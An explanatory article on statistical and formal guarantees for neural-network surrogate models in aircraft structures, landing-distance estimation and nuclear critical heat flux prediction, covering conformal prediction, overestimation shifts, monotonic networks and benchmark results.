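A network can be accurate at every test point while its predictions change sharply between those points. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda et al., 2024) checks for such changes in Airbus networks that predict 81 stresses from 216 loads. The check lets each load vary by up to 5% and requires every predicted stress to stay within 5% of its original value, with a fixed allowance for small stresses.

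They first searched for a change in the loads that broke the rule. Where they found none, they calculated guaranteed bounds on the network's output, then used a slower exact method for the few points still undecided. Of 1,000 test points, 442 failed in one network and 448 failed in another that had trained for 250 times as long.

These failures are not necessarily errors. Suppose one load adds 100 MPa to a stress and another subtracts 60 MPa, leaving 40 MPa. If the first rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the correct stress is 105 − 57 = 48 MPa, an increase of 20%, so even a perfect surrogate would fail the test. To find out which failures are real, engineers would have to run the original simulation with the changed loads. The method does cover every combination of loads within 5% of a test point, which no amount of sampling can do.

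### Has a network changed a certified margin?

None of these studies reports that a network changed a certified margin. Lacasa and colleagues write that aviation still has no clear definition of a certifiable validation procedure for industrial surrogates, and offer their pipeline to fill this gap. Ladrón and colleagues describe their surrogate as a complement to traditional methods. The networks that Ducoffe and colleagues tested were research prototypes, less mature than the versions Airbus was developing for maintenance.

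Airbus uses surrogates widely. In *Surrogate Models at Airbus*, Grihon writes that their purposes include replacing slow simulations and building models from measurements. He calls validation a particularly sensitive subject and says Airbus has introduced its own methods for it, but he doesn't mention reducing any margins.

In the abstract of a talk on structural certification, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks how manufacturers could do less physical testing without reducing safety, which is the closest thing to a change in the required evidence. It focuses on new structures similar to existing ones, where earlier tests already support the computer model. The reserve-factor network would have to meet a similar condition, because it was tested against a stress analysis, not real panels.

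## Landing-distance surrogates and statistical guarantees

Unlike the reserve-factor network, which was dangerous when it predicted too high a value, a landing-distance surrogate is dangerous when it predicts too low a value. Suppose an aircraft needs 1,850 m to stop on an 1,800 m runway. If the surrogate predicts 1,750 m, the crew may land and run off the end. If it overestimates the distance for an aircraft that could have stopped in time, the crew may divert or carry less load, which costs money but does not cause an overrun.

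Researchers at Airbus and their partners have used this asymmetry to make the problem easier, accepting some loss of accuracy while trying to prove that a surrogate almost never underestimates braking distance. Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, explains that the physics-based reference model, which the authorities have already validated, needs too much memory and computing time to run on board. A small neural network could replace it in a system that warns pilots of a likely overrun.

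Overestimates can be harmful, since pilots may start to ignore a system that gives too many false warnings. Ducoffe also notes that safety requires more than overestimation. For example, a network that predicted a shorter distance for a faster landing would be hard to trust even if both predictions were long enough.

### Shifting every prediction upward

In *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (2020), Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta define safety as a probability. Let S(X) be the surrogate's prediction and M(X) the reference model's, for an input X drawn at random from a stated distribution. The surrogate is (1 − ε)-safe if

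P(S(X) ≥ M(X)) ≥ 1 − ε

so it may underestimate the reference for at most a fraction ε of inputs. Their method has four steps.

1. Train a network on results from the reference model.
2. Compare it with the reference on a separate calibration set and find the largest underestimate.
3. Add that amount to every prediction, so that no underestimates remain in the calibration set.
4. Calculate an upper limit on the rate of underestimates for new inputs.

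The last step uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an observed rate is likely to be from the true one. Let p be the true rate of underestimates and p̂ the rate observed in n independent tests. For a surrogate that engineers fixed before the tests, a standard form of the inequality gives

p ≤ p̂ + √(2p(1 − p) ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n)

with confidence 1 − δ. When the tests show no underestimates, this works out at roughly p ≤ 2.6 ln(1/δ)/n.

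However, the engineers chose the shift after seeing the calibration errors, so the surrogate was not fixed beforehand. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta therefore prove a version that holds for every possible shift at once, including one chosen from the same data.

Ducoffe's slides report results for 544,000 training, 181,000 calibration and 181,000 test inputs. Before any shift, two networks had mean squared errors of 5.3 and 5.7 but underestimated the landing distance for 55% and 53% of inputs. The second network was trained with an asymmetric penalty, which made almost no difference.

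After the shift, the guaranteed limit on the rate of underestimates was 4 in 10,000, with δ equal to one in a billion. The observed rate on the 181,000 test inputs was no more than 1 in 100,000, which means at most one underestimate.

The shift raised the mean squared errors of the two networks to 112 and 142. For a third network, trained with a penalty that anticipated the shift, the figure reached 94. Ducoffe does not give the units, but judging by the square roots, the typical error grew from about 2.3 to between 9.7 and 11.9, and almost all of it was now overestimation. The error grew because the worst calibration case determines the shift for every landing, including those the network already predicted well.

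### How many tests without a failure

A simpler formula gives the number of tests needed when none of them fails. If a surrogate underestimates a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all miss the problem is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Engineers want this chance to be no more than δ:

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

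n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests with δ of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 405 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 20,713 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | About 21 billion |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9999999% takes only about seven times as many tests, but ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. The first entry, 59 tests for a 95/95 limit, is also a familiar number in reactor analysis.

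The formula assumes that no test fails. If engineers accept one failure, they need 93 tests for the same 95/95 limit. They have to choose between these plans before testing starts. If they ran 59 tests, saw one failure and then extended the series to 93, a bad surrogate would have two chances to pass.

The formula also applies to the shifted surrogate, even though the engineers chose the shift from the calibration data. Let u be the size of underestimate that only a fraction ε of inputs exceed. The largest calibration underestimate is at most u only if all n calibration underestimates are, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 181,000 calibration inputs and the same δ, the formula gives a limit of about 1.1 in 10,000, roughly a quarter of the reported 4 in 10,000. The more general theorem is still useful for a smaller shift that leaves a few underestimates in the calibration set.

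### Why simulator runs count only towards the simulator

A computer could run three billion tests, but at one second each they would take a single processor 95 years. The larger problem is that a simulator run tests only S − M, the difference between the surrogate and the simulator.

If the reference model assumes 10% more tyre grip than a wet runway provides, an aircraft that stops in 1,000 m in the model needs 1,100 m in reality. A shifted prediction of 1,012 m would still count as a success because it exceeds the model's 1,000 m, and more runs would not change that.

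Esposito and Picchiami, in *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*, show that a surrogate with a guarantee against its simulator can save time. They estimated how far the water level in a drinking-water tank strays from its target on average. With the simulator alone, this took about 60,610 runs and six hours. With a surrogate, it took 1,000 simulator runs for training, about 4,470 to measure the surrogate's error, and 32 minutes in total.

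The surrogate's average relative error was about 1.1%, and the method accounts for this in the final answer. If the average error exceeds the accuracy the user asked for, the method reports that the surrogate isn't good enough. This saves computation for anyone who already trusts the simulator. But the guarantee covers only an average over a stated distribution of operating conditions, which can be accurate even if the surrogate badly underestimates the landing distance in a few dangerous cases.

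To get a 95/95 limit on S − y, the error relative to reality, engineers would need at least 59 measured landings that are independent and representative of those in service. Fifty-nine landings by one aircraft on the same dry runway would be much weaker evidence.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on a calibration set to attach a limit or an interval to each new prediction. Suppose engineers have nine measured landings held out from the surrogate's training and want an upper limit on landing distance that holds for 80% of landings.

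1. Subtract the predicted distance from the measured one for each landing, so that a positive result is an underestimate. In order, the results are −31, −18, −12, −5, 2, 6, 11, 19 and 34 m.
2. Multiply the number of landings plus one by the target coverage, and round up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8.
3. Take the eighth value in the list, 19 m.
4. Add it to each new prediction. If the surrogate predicts 1,200 m, the upper limit is 1,219 m.

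This works because the error on a tenth landing from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth value. The argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the surrogate, although a poor surrogate gets a larger correction.

Nine landings are too few for a 95% limit. The calculation gives 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there is no tenth value. Engineers would need at least 19 landings. For an interval with upper and lower limits, they follow the same steps with the absolute errors.

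### What changes for small datasets

The 80% in this example is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. They have only one, and its nine landings may happen to include few large underestimates. If C is the actual coverage of the limit they calculate, n the number of calibration points and m the rank they use, C follows a beta distribution:

C ~ Beta(m, n − m + 1)

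With n = 9 and m = 8, there is a 44% chance that the actual coverage is below 80% and a 7% chance that it is below 60%.

More data reduce this spread, but slowly. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues calculate that with 100 calibration points and a target of 90%, about 46% of conformal predictors have an actual coverage below 90%, and about 10% have one below 86%. They propose a different guarantee for such cases:

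P(C ≥ C_min) ≥ 1 − α

Engineers choose the lowest coverage they can accept, C_min, and the confidence they want, 1 − α, then use the beta distribution to find the lowest rank that satisfies both. With 100 calibration points, the usual method takes the 91st smallest error. To be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage, engineers must take the 96th.

This makes the intervals wider. If the intervals become too wide to be useful, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest lowering the required coverage or confidence, but that should be a last resort for a safety margin. The two methods give nearly the same result with large calibration sets.

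The largest calibration error has the highest rank, and at that rank the beta distribution reduces to the zero-failure formula. A 95/95 limit therefore needs at least 59 calibration points, whichever rank is used.

The change matters most when engineers calibrate separately for different regions, as they might for each stringer in the fuselage pipeline, because even a large dataset can then leave only a few dozen points per region. However, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues tested their method on artificial errors drawn from a known distribution. Those tests confirm the mathematics but cannot show how well the method works on real errors, which may not come from a single stable distribution.

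### The guarantee belongs to an input distribution

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and future cases come from the same distribution. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption will not hold perfectly in practice and recommend checking coverage on unseen data.

As with the fuselage stringers, a surrogate can perform well overall but badly on a small group of cases. If 1 in 1,000 of the sampled landings are on snow, it could underestimate the distance for 40% of them and still meet a limit of 4 underestimates per 10,000 landings.

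Ducoffe therefore warns that the choice of input region affects what the guarantee means. Authorities want the region to cover more than the conditions expected in service, and one surrogate may be used for several kinds of operation. But if engineers sample evenly from a very wide region, the conditions pilots usually meet may make up only a small share of the tests.

One solution is to give a separate guarantee for each part of the region. *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024) does this by combining conformal prediction with surrogates, so designers can choose to operate where they have enough assurance. Esposito and Picchiami object that this kind of approach becomes impractical with many inputs because the number of parts grows too fast.

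### Reweighting and where it stops

If engineers know how the distribution has changed, they can sometimes correct for it. They give each calibration case a weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where p_old is the density of inputs in the calibration data and p_new the density in service. Cases that have become more common then count for more. The table shows an invented example for a surrogate that already has a fixed upward shift.

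| Runway | Share of calibration | Share in service | Weight | Rate of underestimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 80% | 45% | 0.56 | 2% |
| Wet | 20% | 45% | 2.25 | 14% |
| Snow | 0% | 10% | Undefined | Unknown |

In the calibration data, the overall rate of underestimates is 4.4%. With the new weights, dry and wet landings alone contribute 7.2 percentage points. Snowy landings make up 10% of landings in service but none of the calibration data, so their weight would be 0.10 divided by zero. They could contribute anything from 0 to 10 percentage points. The rate in service is therefore between 7.2% and 17.2%, and more data from dry and wet landings would not narrow that range.

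Reweighting can be unreliable even when every weight is defined. If only one of 1,000 calibration landings is on a wet runway but half of the landings in service are, that one landing gets a weight of 500 and counts as much as the other 999 combined.

The method also assumes that the relationship between inputs and errors has stayed the same. If the brakes have worn and brake wear is not an input, the old errors are misleading however carefully engineers weight them. The air-quality sensor that responded differently in winter had this problem.

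In *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025) developed a method for controlling error rates when the inputs change in this way. They tested it on artificial fraud data and on image classification, where it was less conservative than existing methods that discard calibration cases until the rest resemble the new distribution. Neither test involved predicting an engineering quantity.

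A surrogate's inputs may follow a different distribution in service than in simulation. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) addresses this type of problem. Engineers may know the simulator's input distribution exactly, because they chose it, but still have to guess the one in service.

Without further assumptions, the best a conformal method can do for true extrapolation is to give no finite interval. In the comparison by Lawal and colleagues, one conformal method did roughly this for nearly every point beyond the training data.

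### Guarantees for every input in a region

A different kind of guarantee covers every input in a region, regardless of how often each one occurs. No finite number of tests can provide this alone, because the reference model's output could take any value between test points. Engineers also have to assume something about how the reference model behaves there.

*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) assumes that the reference model is monotonic, meaning here that its output never falls when an input rises. For example, braking distance never falls when speed rises. Inputs that shorten the distance, such as grip, only need a change of sign. The method has three parts.

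1. Divide the region into boxes and run the reference model at the upper corner of each box, where every input is highest. No point in the box can have a larger output.
2. Build a network that is also monotonic. It is enough to use non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease.
3. Train the network until its output at each box's lower corner is at least the reference value at the upper corner.

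For any x in a box with lower corner a and upper corner b, it follows that

S(x) ≥ S(a) ≥ M(b) ≥ M(x)

so the network cannot underestimate the reference anywhere in the region.

This makes the network overestimate distances, by an amount that depends on the size of the boxes. Suppose the reference braking distance in metres is v²/4, where v is the speed in metres per second. At 61 m/s, the distance is 930 m. If one box covers 60 to 70 m/s, the network has to predict at least 1,225 m for every speed in it, which is 32% too long at 61 m/s. If the box covers only 61 to 62 m/s, the minimum prediction falls to 961 m, which is 3% too long at 61 m/s.

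Smaller boxes soon require a lot of computation when there are several inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into 20 intervals produces 3.2 million boxes. Gauffriau and colleagues reduce the number by splitting a box only if the reference changes a lot across it, but they acknowledge that the method suits only a moderate number of inputs.

Ducoffe's slides report results on an industrial dataset, where an ordinary network had a root-mean-square error of 3.3. Adding 300 to every training distance made underestimates much less likely, but didn't prove that there were none, and it raised the error to 302.6. The network guaranteed to overestimate had an error of 445.7. A guaranteed overestimate can therefore be far more conservative than a probable one, and may be too conservative for some uses.

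The method can also work with a fixed dataset, but only if some data point has inputs that are all at least as high as those of the new case. The bowed column's deflection, for example, always increases with load, yet with results only up to a load ratio of 0.5, the method gives no upper limit at 0.6. This is because monotonicity is enough to fill gaps between known results but doesn't limit how steeply the output rises beyond the last one.

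### Calculating bounds on a network

Engineers can also train a network in the usual way and calculate bounds on its output afterwards. The simplest method follows the lowest and highest possible values through each layer.

Suppose a tiny network has one input x between 0 and 1. One hidden unit calculates x, the other calculates 1 − x, and the output is their sum, which always equals 1. Each unit can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so adding their limits gives output bounds of 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but much too wide, because they don't account for one unit falling as the other rises. If engineers split the input range at 0.5 and repeat the calculation on each half, the bounds narrow to 0.5 and 1.5.

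CROWN, a more advanced method that Ducoffe describes, tracks how each unit depends on the input by enclosing it between two straight lines. In the tiny example, it would add x to 1 − x and get exactly 1.

These bounds describe only the network, so proving that it overestimates also requires information about the reference model. If the reference is monotonic, its highest value in a box is again at the upper corner, and the proof succeeds if the network's lowest possible output in the box is at least that value. The network itself does not have to be monotonic. Engineers can split the box further to tighten the network's bounds without running the reference again.

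Slides from ANITI (2024), an AI research institute in Toulouse, compare this kind of limit with sampling for two simple functions. For a sine curve, the proven upper limit on the surrogate's error was 0.098, and the estimate from samples was 0.087. For a more irregular function, they were 0.53 and 0.42. The true maximum error lies between the two values, so when the gap is small, engineers who use the proven limit overestimate that error only slightly.

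Bounds are quick to calculate but may be too loose to decide every case, while exact methods can take much longer. Ducoffe compared them on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with the inputs divided into 304,000 boxes. Calculating bounds took 7 to 15 minutes and proved 70% to 84% of the boxes safe, depending on the network. The exact method took from just over 4 hours to 198 hours.

An exact analysis of a braking-distance network took less than 10 hours on a laptop, which is acceptable for a calculation that engineers do once before certification. Larger networks are harder to analyze, and *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) reports that existing exact and bounding methods do not scale to networks that label every part of an image. A surrogate with a few dozen inputs is usually much smaller, so this limit affects engineers less than developers of vision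 systems.

### Proving that a formula behaves plausibly

In *Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Certification Using Symbolic Regression* (2025), researchers at the University of Stuttgart instead use a formula short enough to analyse by hand. They first write down a behaviour envelope, a list of properties that experts expect from the real system. They then use symbolic regression, a computer search through combinations of simple functions, to find a formula that fits the data. Finally, they prove that the formula has the listed properties throughout the region.

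Their example is a Mini-Nimbus sailplane, whose rate of descent v_s depends on its airspeed v. The envelope requires a continuous curve with a single minimum and no oscillations. The best glide ratio, the distance flown per metre of height lost, has to be between 25, typical of an old wooden glider, and 70, the best available today. The search found

v_s = 1.03 / [cos((v/190)^(−1.28) − 2.91) + 0.73]

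with v in km/h and v_s in metres per second. Its largest error on the data was 1.7% of the average rate of descent.

The proof uses ordinary calculus. The curve has no break between 67.5 and 190 km/h because the expression inside the cosine stays between −1.91 and 0.86, and the denominator would be zero only when that expression is about ±2.39. The curve has one minimum, at 82.6 km/h, where the sailplane descends at 0.6 m/s. The sailplane's best glide ratio is 41.5.

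This rules out wild behaviour between data points, which a held-out test might miss, but it doesn't show that the formula is accurate there. A formula with a best glide ratio of 60 would also satisfy the envelope, although it would understate the rate of descent at that speed by about 30%. Accuracy therefore has to be established from the data, and this example uses the same few points for both fitting and testing. The paper's conclusion that the model can safely be assumed valid is too strong.

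The method also depends on experts knowing the right properties. An envelope that left out stall would not protect against a formula that ignored stall. One curve is also easier to describe than a surface with 26 inputs, where experts may not know how many peaks to expect. The paper suggests trying a more extensive system next.

The first condition in the sailplane envelope is that the formula is used only within the range of the data. A comparison with the paper's other formula, which comes from a derivation based on flight physics, shows why. At 190 km/h, both formulas give a rate of descent of about 2.6 m/s. At 250 km/h, the physics-based formula gives 5.6 m/s and the symbolic regression formula gives 7.6 m/s. At about 316 km/h, the denominator of the symbolic regression formula reaches zero, and the predicted rate of descent becomes infinite.

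## Critical heat flux in nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers have an explicit rule for calculating margin from prediction error, so in principle a short calculation could justify a smaller margin for a more accurate surrogate. They also have data from thousands of physical tests, so they can check the surrogate against measurements held out from its training.

### When boiling stops cooling the fuel

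Water cools a fuel rod very well during nucleate boiling, when small bubbles form on the hot surface and break away. The heat flux is the power leaving each square metre of that surface. The critical heat flux is the level at which the water can no longer keep the surface wet and the surface temperature jumps. Above it, the wall of the rod oxidises faster and the rod may fail (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*).

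The mechanism depends on the type of reactor. In a pressurised-water reactor, the coolant is mostly liquid, and vapour can form an insulating film over the rods. In a boiling-water reactor, steam fills the middle of the channel, and the thin film of water covering the rods can dry out.

Engineers mostly predict critical heat flux with correlations, which are formulas fitted to tests on electrically heated channels. The Biasi and Bowring correlations, two of the most widely used, were fitted to about 4,500 and 3,800 measurements, according to Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*. A neural network makes the same prediction using many more adjustable parameters.

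The safety measure for a pressurised-water reactor is the departure from nucleate boiling ratio, the predicted critical heat flux divided by the actual heat flux. If the prediction is 2,000 kW/m² and a fuel rod gives off 1,250 kW/m², the ratio is 1.6. Operators must keep the lowest ratio in the core above a limit, which is greater than 1 because the prediction may be too high. Boiling-water reactors have a similar ratio based on power.

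### From prediction error to a limit

US licensing usually applies a 95/95 limit, which requires at least a 95% probability, with 95% confidence, that the hottest rod does not reach critical heat flux during normal operation or disturbances expected during the plant's life.

To find the limit, engineers divide each measured critical heat flux by the predicted one. Suppose these ratios average 1 and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that there are very many of them. Then 95% of the ratios are above 1 − 1.645s. If the prediction is P and the actual heat flux is q, the rod is safe in 95% of cases as long as q is no more than P(1 − 1.645s), which means

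P/q ≥ 1/(1 − 1.645s)

The table applies this to a predicted critical heat flux of 2,000 kW/m².

| Standard deviation of the ratios | Limit | Highest allowed heat flux |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.07 | 1,868 kW/m² |
| 0.10 | 1.20 | 1,671 kW/m² |
| 0.20 | 1.49 | 1,342 kW/m² |

If a surrogate with a deviation of 0.04 replaced a correlation with a deviation of 0.10, the hottest part of the rod would be allowed to produce about 12% more heat. A plant may not be able to use the full increase, because other limits also apply.

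The fewer tests engineers have, the larger the factor they need in place of 1.645 to be 95% confident. The factor is about 2.22 for 30 tests, 1.93 for 100 and 1.73 for 1,000. For a standard deviation of 0.10, the limits become 1.29, 1.24 and 1.21. If the ratios don't follow a normal distribution, engineers can use the ranked results instead, as in the formula that required 59 landings without a failure.

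The lower limit is justified only where engineers have measured the smaller error. If a plant adopts the limit of 1.07 and runs a rod exactly at that limit in conditions where the surrogate's deviation is 0.20, the chance that the rod is beyond its critical heat flux is 37% rather than 5%. Under the old limit of 1.20, the chance would be 21% with the same deviation.

A consistent error can be almost as harmful as a wider spread. If the standard deviation stays at 0.04 but the measured values average 0.95 of the predictions, the chance of reaching critical heat flux at a limit of 1.07 is 35%.

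### The range attached to the limit

A vendor seeking approval for a critical heat flux correlation has to specify the fuel design and range of pressure, flow and other conditions it covers, and support that range with tests. The correlation's limit does not apply outside that range.

These ranges can be narrower than the correlations' wide use suggests. *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives 14.0 MPa as the highest pressure at which the Biasi and Bowring correlations are both valid, but a pressurised-water reactor typically runs at about 15.5 MPa.

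Correlations can make very large errors outside their valid range. When Furlong and colleagues applied the Biasi correlation to a broad set of tube tests, its largest error was over 4,600%. They attribute its erratic predictions to cases outside that range. Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* that both correlations can even predict a negative critical heat flux near the limits of their applicability.

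### The international benchmark

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), runs a benchmark that lets research groups test learned models on the same data. OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* describes the database, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supplied. It contains 24,579 measurements from 59 sources, collected over 60 years. All come from vertical, water-cooled tubes heated evenly along their length.

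The baseline is the 2006 Groeneveld lookup table, which the nuclear industry uses widely. Its developers built it from the same database.

The first phase had four tasks. Participants could start by looking for a better set of inputs, though most skipped this. They then fitted and tuned their models, checked them for overfitting, and predicted a blind dataset whose critical heat fluxes they had not seen.

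The standard inputs are the tube's diameter and heated length, the pressure, the mass flux and the outlet quality. Mass flux is the mass of water passing through each square metre of the channel per second. Quality is roughly the fraction of the flow that is steam. It is calculated from the flow's energy, so it is negative when the water is below its boiling point.

Le Corre and colleagues presented preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions in September 2025. The table shows how much the better models reduced the error compared with the lookup table.

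| Data | Position relative to the database | Error compared with the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Public database | Inside | Up to 3 to 5 times lower |
| Blind data, about 310 points | Inside | Up to 2 to 3 times lower |
| Blind data, 219 points with diameters above 16 mm | Outside | Up to 2 times lower |
| Blind data, 34 points with mass flux above 8,000 kg/m²s | Outside | No comparison possible |

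The advantage shrank on new experiments even inside the training range, and shrank further outside it. These are the best results among 48 models, and a designer would have to choose a model before knowing which would do best.

At large diameters, the models' error was half the lookup table's but still not small. Their errors rose significantly in both regions outside the training range. Alsafadi, Furlong and Wu (2024) had earlier found only slightly larger errors outside their training domain in *Predicting Critical Heat Flux with Uncertainty Quantification and Domain Generalization*, so the result depends heavily on which region is withheld from training.

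Tree-based models seemed to extrapolate better than neural networks, which got noticeably worse at large diameters. The result for buildings with more glazing was the opposite. Beyond its training range, a tree predicts a constant value, which works well only if the critical heat flux changes little there.

The organisers also asked for predictions along ten slices, in which one input varies and the others stay fixed. Most models showed no obvious overfitting, but their predictions differed widely from one another wherever there were no data, including in gaps inside the database's overall range.

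With only five inputs, the organisers could use a convex hull to identify extrapolation. They measured how much the hull's volume grew when they added a blind point and took the fifth root to get a distance. This distance is zero for any point inside the hull, even if the point lies in a gap in the data.

The published results are still incomplete. OECD NEA lists the full report on the first phase for the end of 2026.

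### Correcting a correlation instead of replacing it

A hybrid model keeps an existing correlation and trains a network to correct it.

1. Use the correlation to predict the critical heat flux for each test in the training data.
2. Subtract this prediction from the measured value to get the residual.
3. Train the network to predict the residual from the same inputs.
4. For a new case, add the network's predicted residual to the correlation's prediction.

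This approach is attractive because the correlation already describes the main trends, so the network has less to learn. Furlong and colleagues tested this in their study of uncertainty, using dryout measurements only from the range where both correlations are valid. They trained ensembles of 20 networks, first on 7,350 measurements and then on just nine. The table shows the average error on a random tenth of the data.

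| Model | 7,350 training points | 9 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Networks alone | 1.95% | 35.4% |
| Biasi plus networks | 1.85% | 6.1% |
| Bowring plus networks | 1.88% | 6.4% |

Using the correlations greatly improved accuracy when the models had only nine data points, but hardly helped when data were plentiful. Most of the nine-point models' accuracy came from the correlations, which had average errors of 6.9% and 6.8% on their own. These models therefore also relied indirectly on the thousands of measurements used to develop the correlations, which may include some of the same experiments.

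A correction can also make a correlation worse. Furlong and colleagues corrected the Biasi correlation with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions. With nine training points, the correction raised the correlation's average error to 9.6%.

The uncertainty estimates were much too small in the cases where the hybrids looked most impressive. After training on nine points, the Biasi ensemble's average estimated standard deviation was 1.9%, while its root-mean-square error was 8.8%. Putting 0.019 into the formula gives a limit of 1.03, whereas 0.088 gives 1.17.

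Because the data were split randomly, these test cases fell inside the region covered by the full data. But nine points cover very little of a five-input space, so most of the test cases must have been extrapolations for networks trained on only those points. The correlations were still inside their own ranges, so the comparison can't show what a hybrid does when both of its parts extrapolate.

### Running the models inside a reactor code

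Engineers calculate conditions in a reactor core with computer codes that model the flow of water and steam through the channels between the fuel rods. Furlong and colleagues built three learned models into one of these codes, CTF. One was a neural network alone, and the other two were hybrids based on the Biasi and Bowring correlations. The models were fast enough, taking less than 8 milliseconds for 1,000 evaluations.

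The first test used 2,458 measurements held out at random from the NRC database; 66 of them were outside the convex hull of the training data. The second test used 224 dryout points from the Bennett series, which was published in 1967 and is not in the database. All 224 were inside the hull, in a region with dense training data.

The table gives the root-mean-square relative error in each test and the limit it would imply. The limits are rough because the formula assumes normally distributed errors with a mean of zero. Furlong and colleagues did not calculate limits themselves.

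| Model | Error on NRC data | Rough limit | Error on Bennett data | Rough limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biasi alone | 87.7% | None | 11.5% | 1.23 |
| Bowring alone | 13.4% | 1.28 | 15.6% | 1.34 |
| Network alone | 5.0% | 1.09 | 11.0% | 1.22 |
| Biasi plus network | 12.8% | 1.27 | 5.2% | 1.09 |
| Bowring plus network | 4.3% | 1.08 | 8.8% | 1.17 |

The network alone had more than twice the error on the Bennett tests, even though none of them required extrapolation. If a plant had used the random held-out test to set its limit at 1.09, a rod running at that limit under Bennett-like conditions would have had about a 23% chance of exceeding its critical heat flux.

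Part of the difference may come from the Bennett measurements. The temperature sensors were 8 to 30 cm apart, so it is uncertain exactly where the tube dried out. Furlong and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the models tended to slightly overpredict the critical heat flux. But overprediction is more dangerous than underprediction, so an engineer could not assume that the sensors caused all of it.

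Of the hybrids, the Bowring version was best on the NRC data and the Biasi version was best on the Bennett data. The hybrids also inherited some of the correlations' failures. The largest NRC error was over 4,400% for the Biasi hybrid and 607% for the Bowring hybrid, compared with 68% for the network alone. These extreme cases barely affect the table because Furlong and colleagues excluded each model's 12 largest errors from the NRC averages. They also excluded Bennett cases where a correlation predicted zero.

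### Why percentage errors may not be comparable

A model can have two errors for the same experiment, depending on what the calculation holds fixed. One method uses the measured outlet quality. The other uses the inlet conditions and calculates the heat flux and outlet quality together, because more heat produces more steam. Furlong and colleagues used the second method.

Suppose the true critical heat flux is 4,000(1 − x) kW/m², where x is the outlet quality, and the energy balance in this tube gives x = q/4,000, where q is the heat flux in kW/m². The tube then reaches its critical heat flux at 2,000 kW/m², where x is 0.5. A correlation that overpredicts by 20% at every quality predicts 2,400 kW/m² if the quality is fixed at 0.5. If the inlet conditions are fixed instead, a higher heat flux also produces more steam, which lowers the prediction. The correlation and the energy balance then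 agree at about 2,180 kW/m², an error of only 9%.

The same correlation can have a different error depending on whether inlet conditions or outlet quality are held fixed, so an error of 5% with fixed inlet conditions is not necessarily better than one of 10% with fixed outlet quality. Engineers therefore have to derive the limit using the same method that the plant's safety analysis will use.

### Moving from tubes to flat channels

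Some research reactors use fuel plates separated by narrow rectangular channels, and there are far fewer measurements for these channels than for tubes. Transfer learning applies what a model has learned from plentiful data to a related problem with little data.

In *A Three-Stage Bayesian Transfer Learning Framework to Improve Predictions in Data-Scarce Domains*, Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2025) adapted networks trained on the NRC tube database to 400 tests on rectangular channels.

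1. Train a network on the tube data.
2. Adjust its early layers until a second network can no longer tell from their output whether a case came from a tube or a rectangular channel.
3. Convert the result into a Bayesian network and train it on the rectangular data.

They compared this with training a new network on the rectangular data alone, and with direct transfer, which starts from the tube network but skips the second stage. The table shows average errors on 60 held-out tests.

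| Model | New network | Direct transfer | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 11.5% | 9.3% | 7.4% |
| Biasi plus network | 7.5% | 6.9% | 5.0% |

The Biasi correlation alone had an average error of 15.6%, so both the correlation and the tube data helped. Surprisingly, a correlation developed for rectangular channels had a much larger error, 47.8%.

However, the correlations mostly erred on the safe side, because they usually predicted too low a critical heat flux. The learned corrections reduced the typical error but not the largest. The largest error averaged 47% over repeated training of the three-stage Biasi hybrid, compared with 34% for Biasi alone. Furlong and colleagues trace the largest errors to one test at 151 kW/m², the lowest critical heat flux in the rectangular data. Across 100 training runs of the new network without a correlation, the error at that point ranged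 from 33% to 267%.

The test included some extrapolation, since 17 of the 60 test points were outside the hull when it was calculated with all the inputs. Only two were outside it on a two-dimensional plot of the data. Furlong and colleagues don't report the errors of those 17 points separately, so the averages can't show how well the method extrapolates. The method also needed several hundred rectangular measurements for training. The study supports using tube data to get more out of a small set of tests, but not to replace them.

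### Uneven heating and missing inputs

The tubes in the NRC database have uniform heating, but the power in a real reactor varies along each rod. Bourisaw and colleagues collected 888 tests with uneven heating and 651 with uniform heating. They trained a network on uniform cases, and it predicted other uniform cases fairly accurately but was significantly less accurate on the uneven ones.

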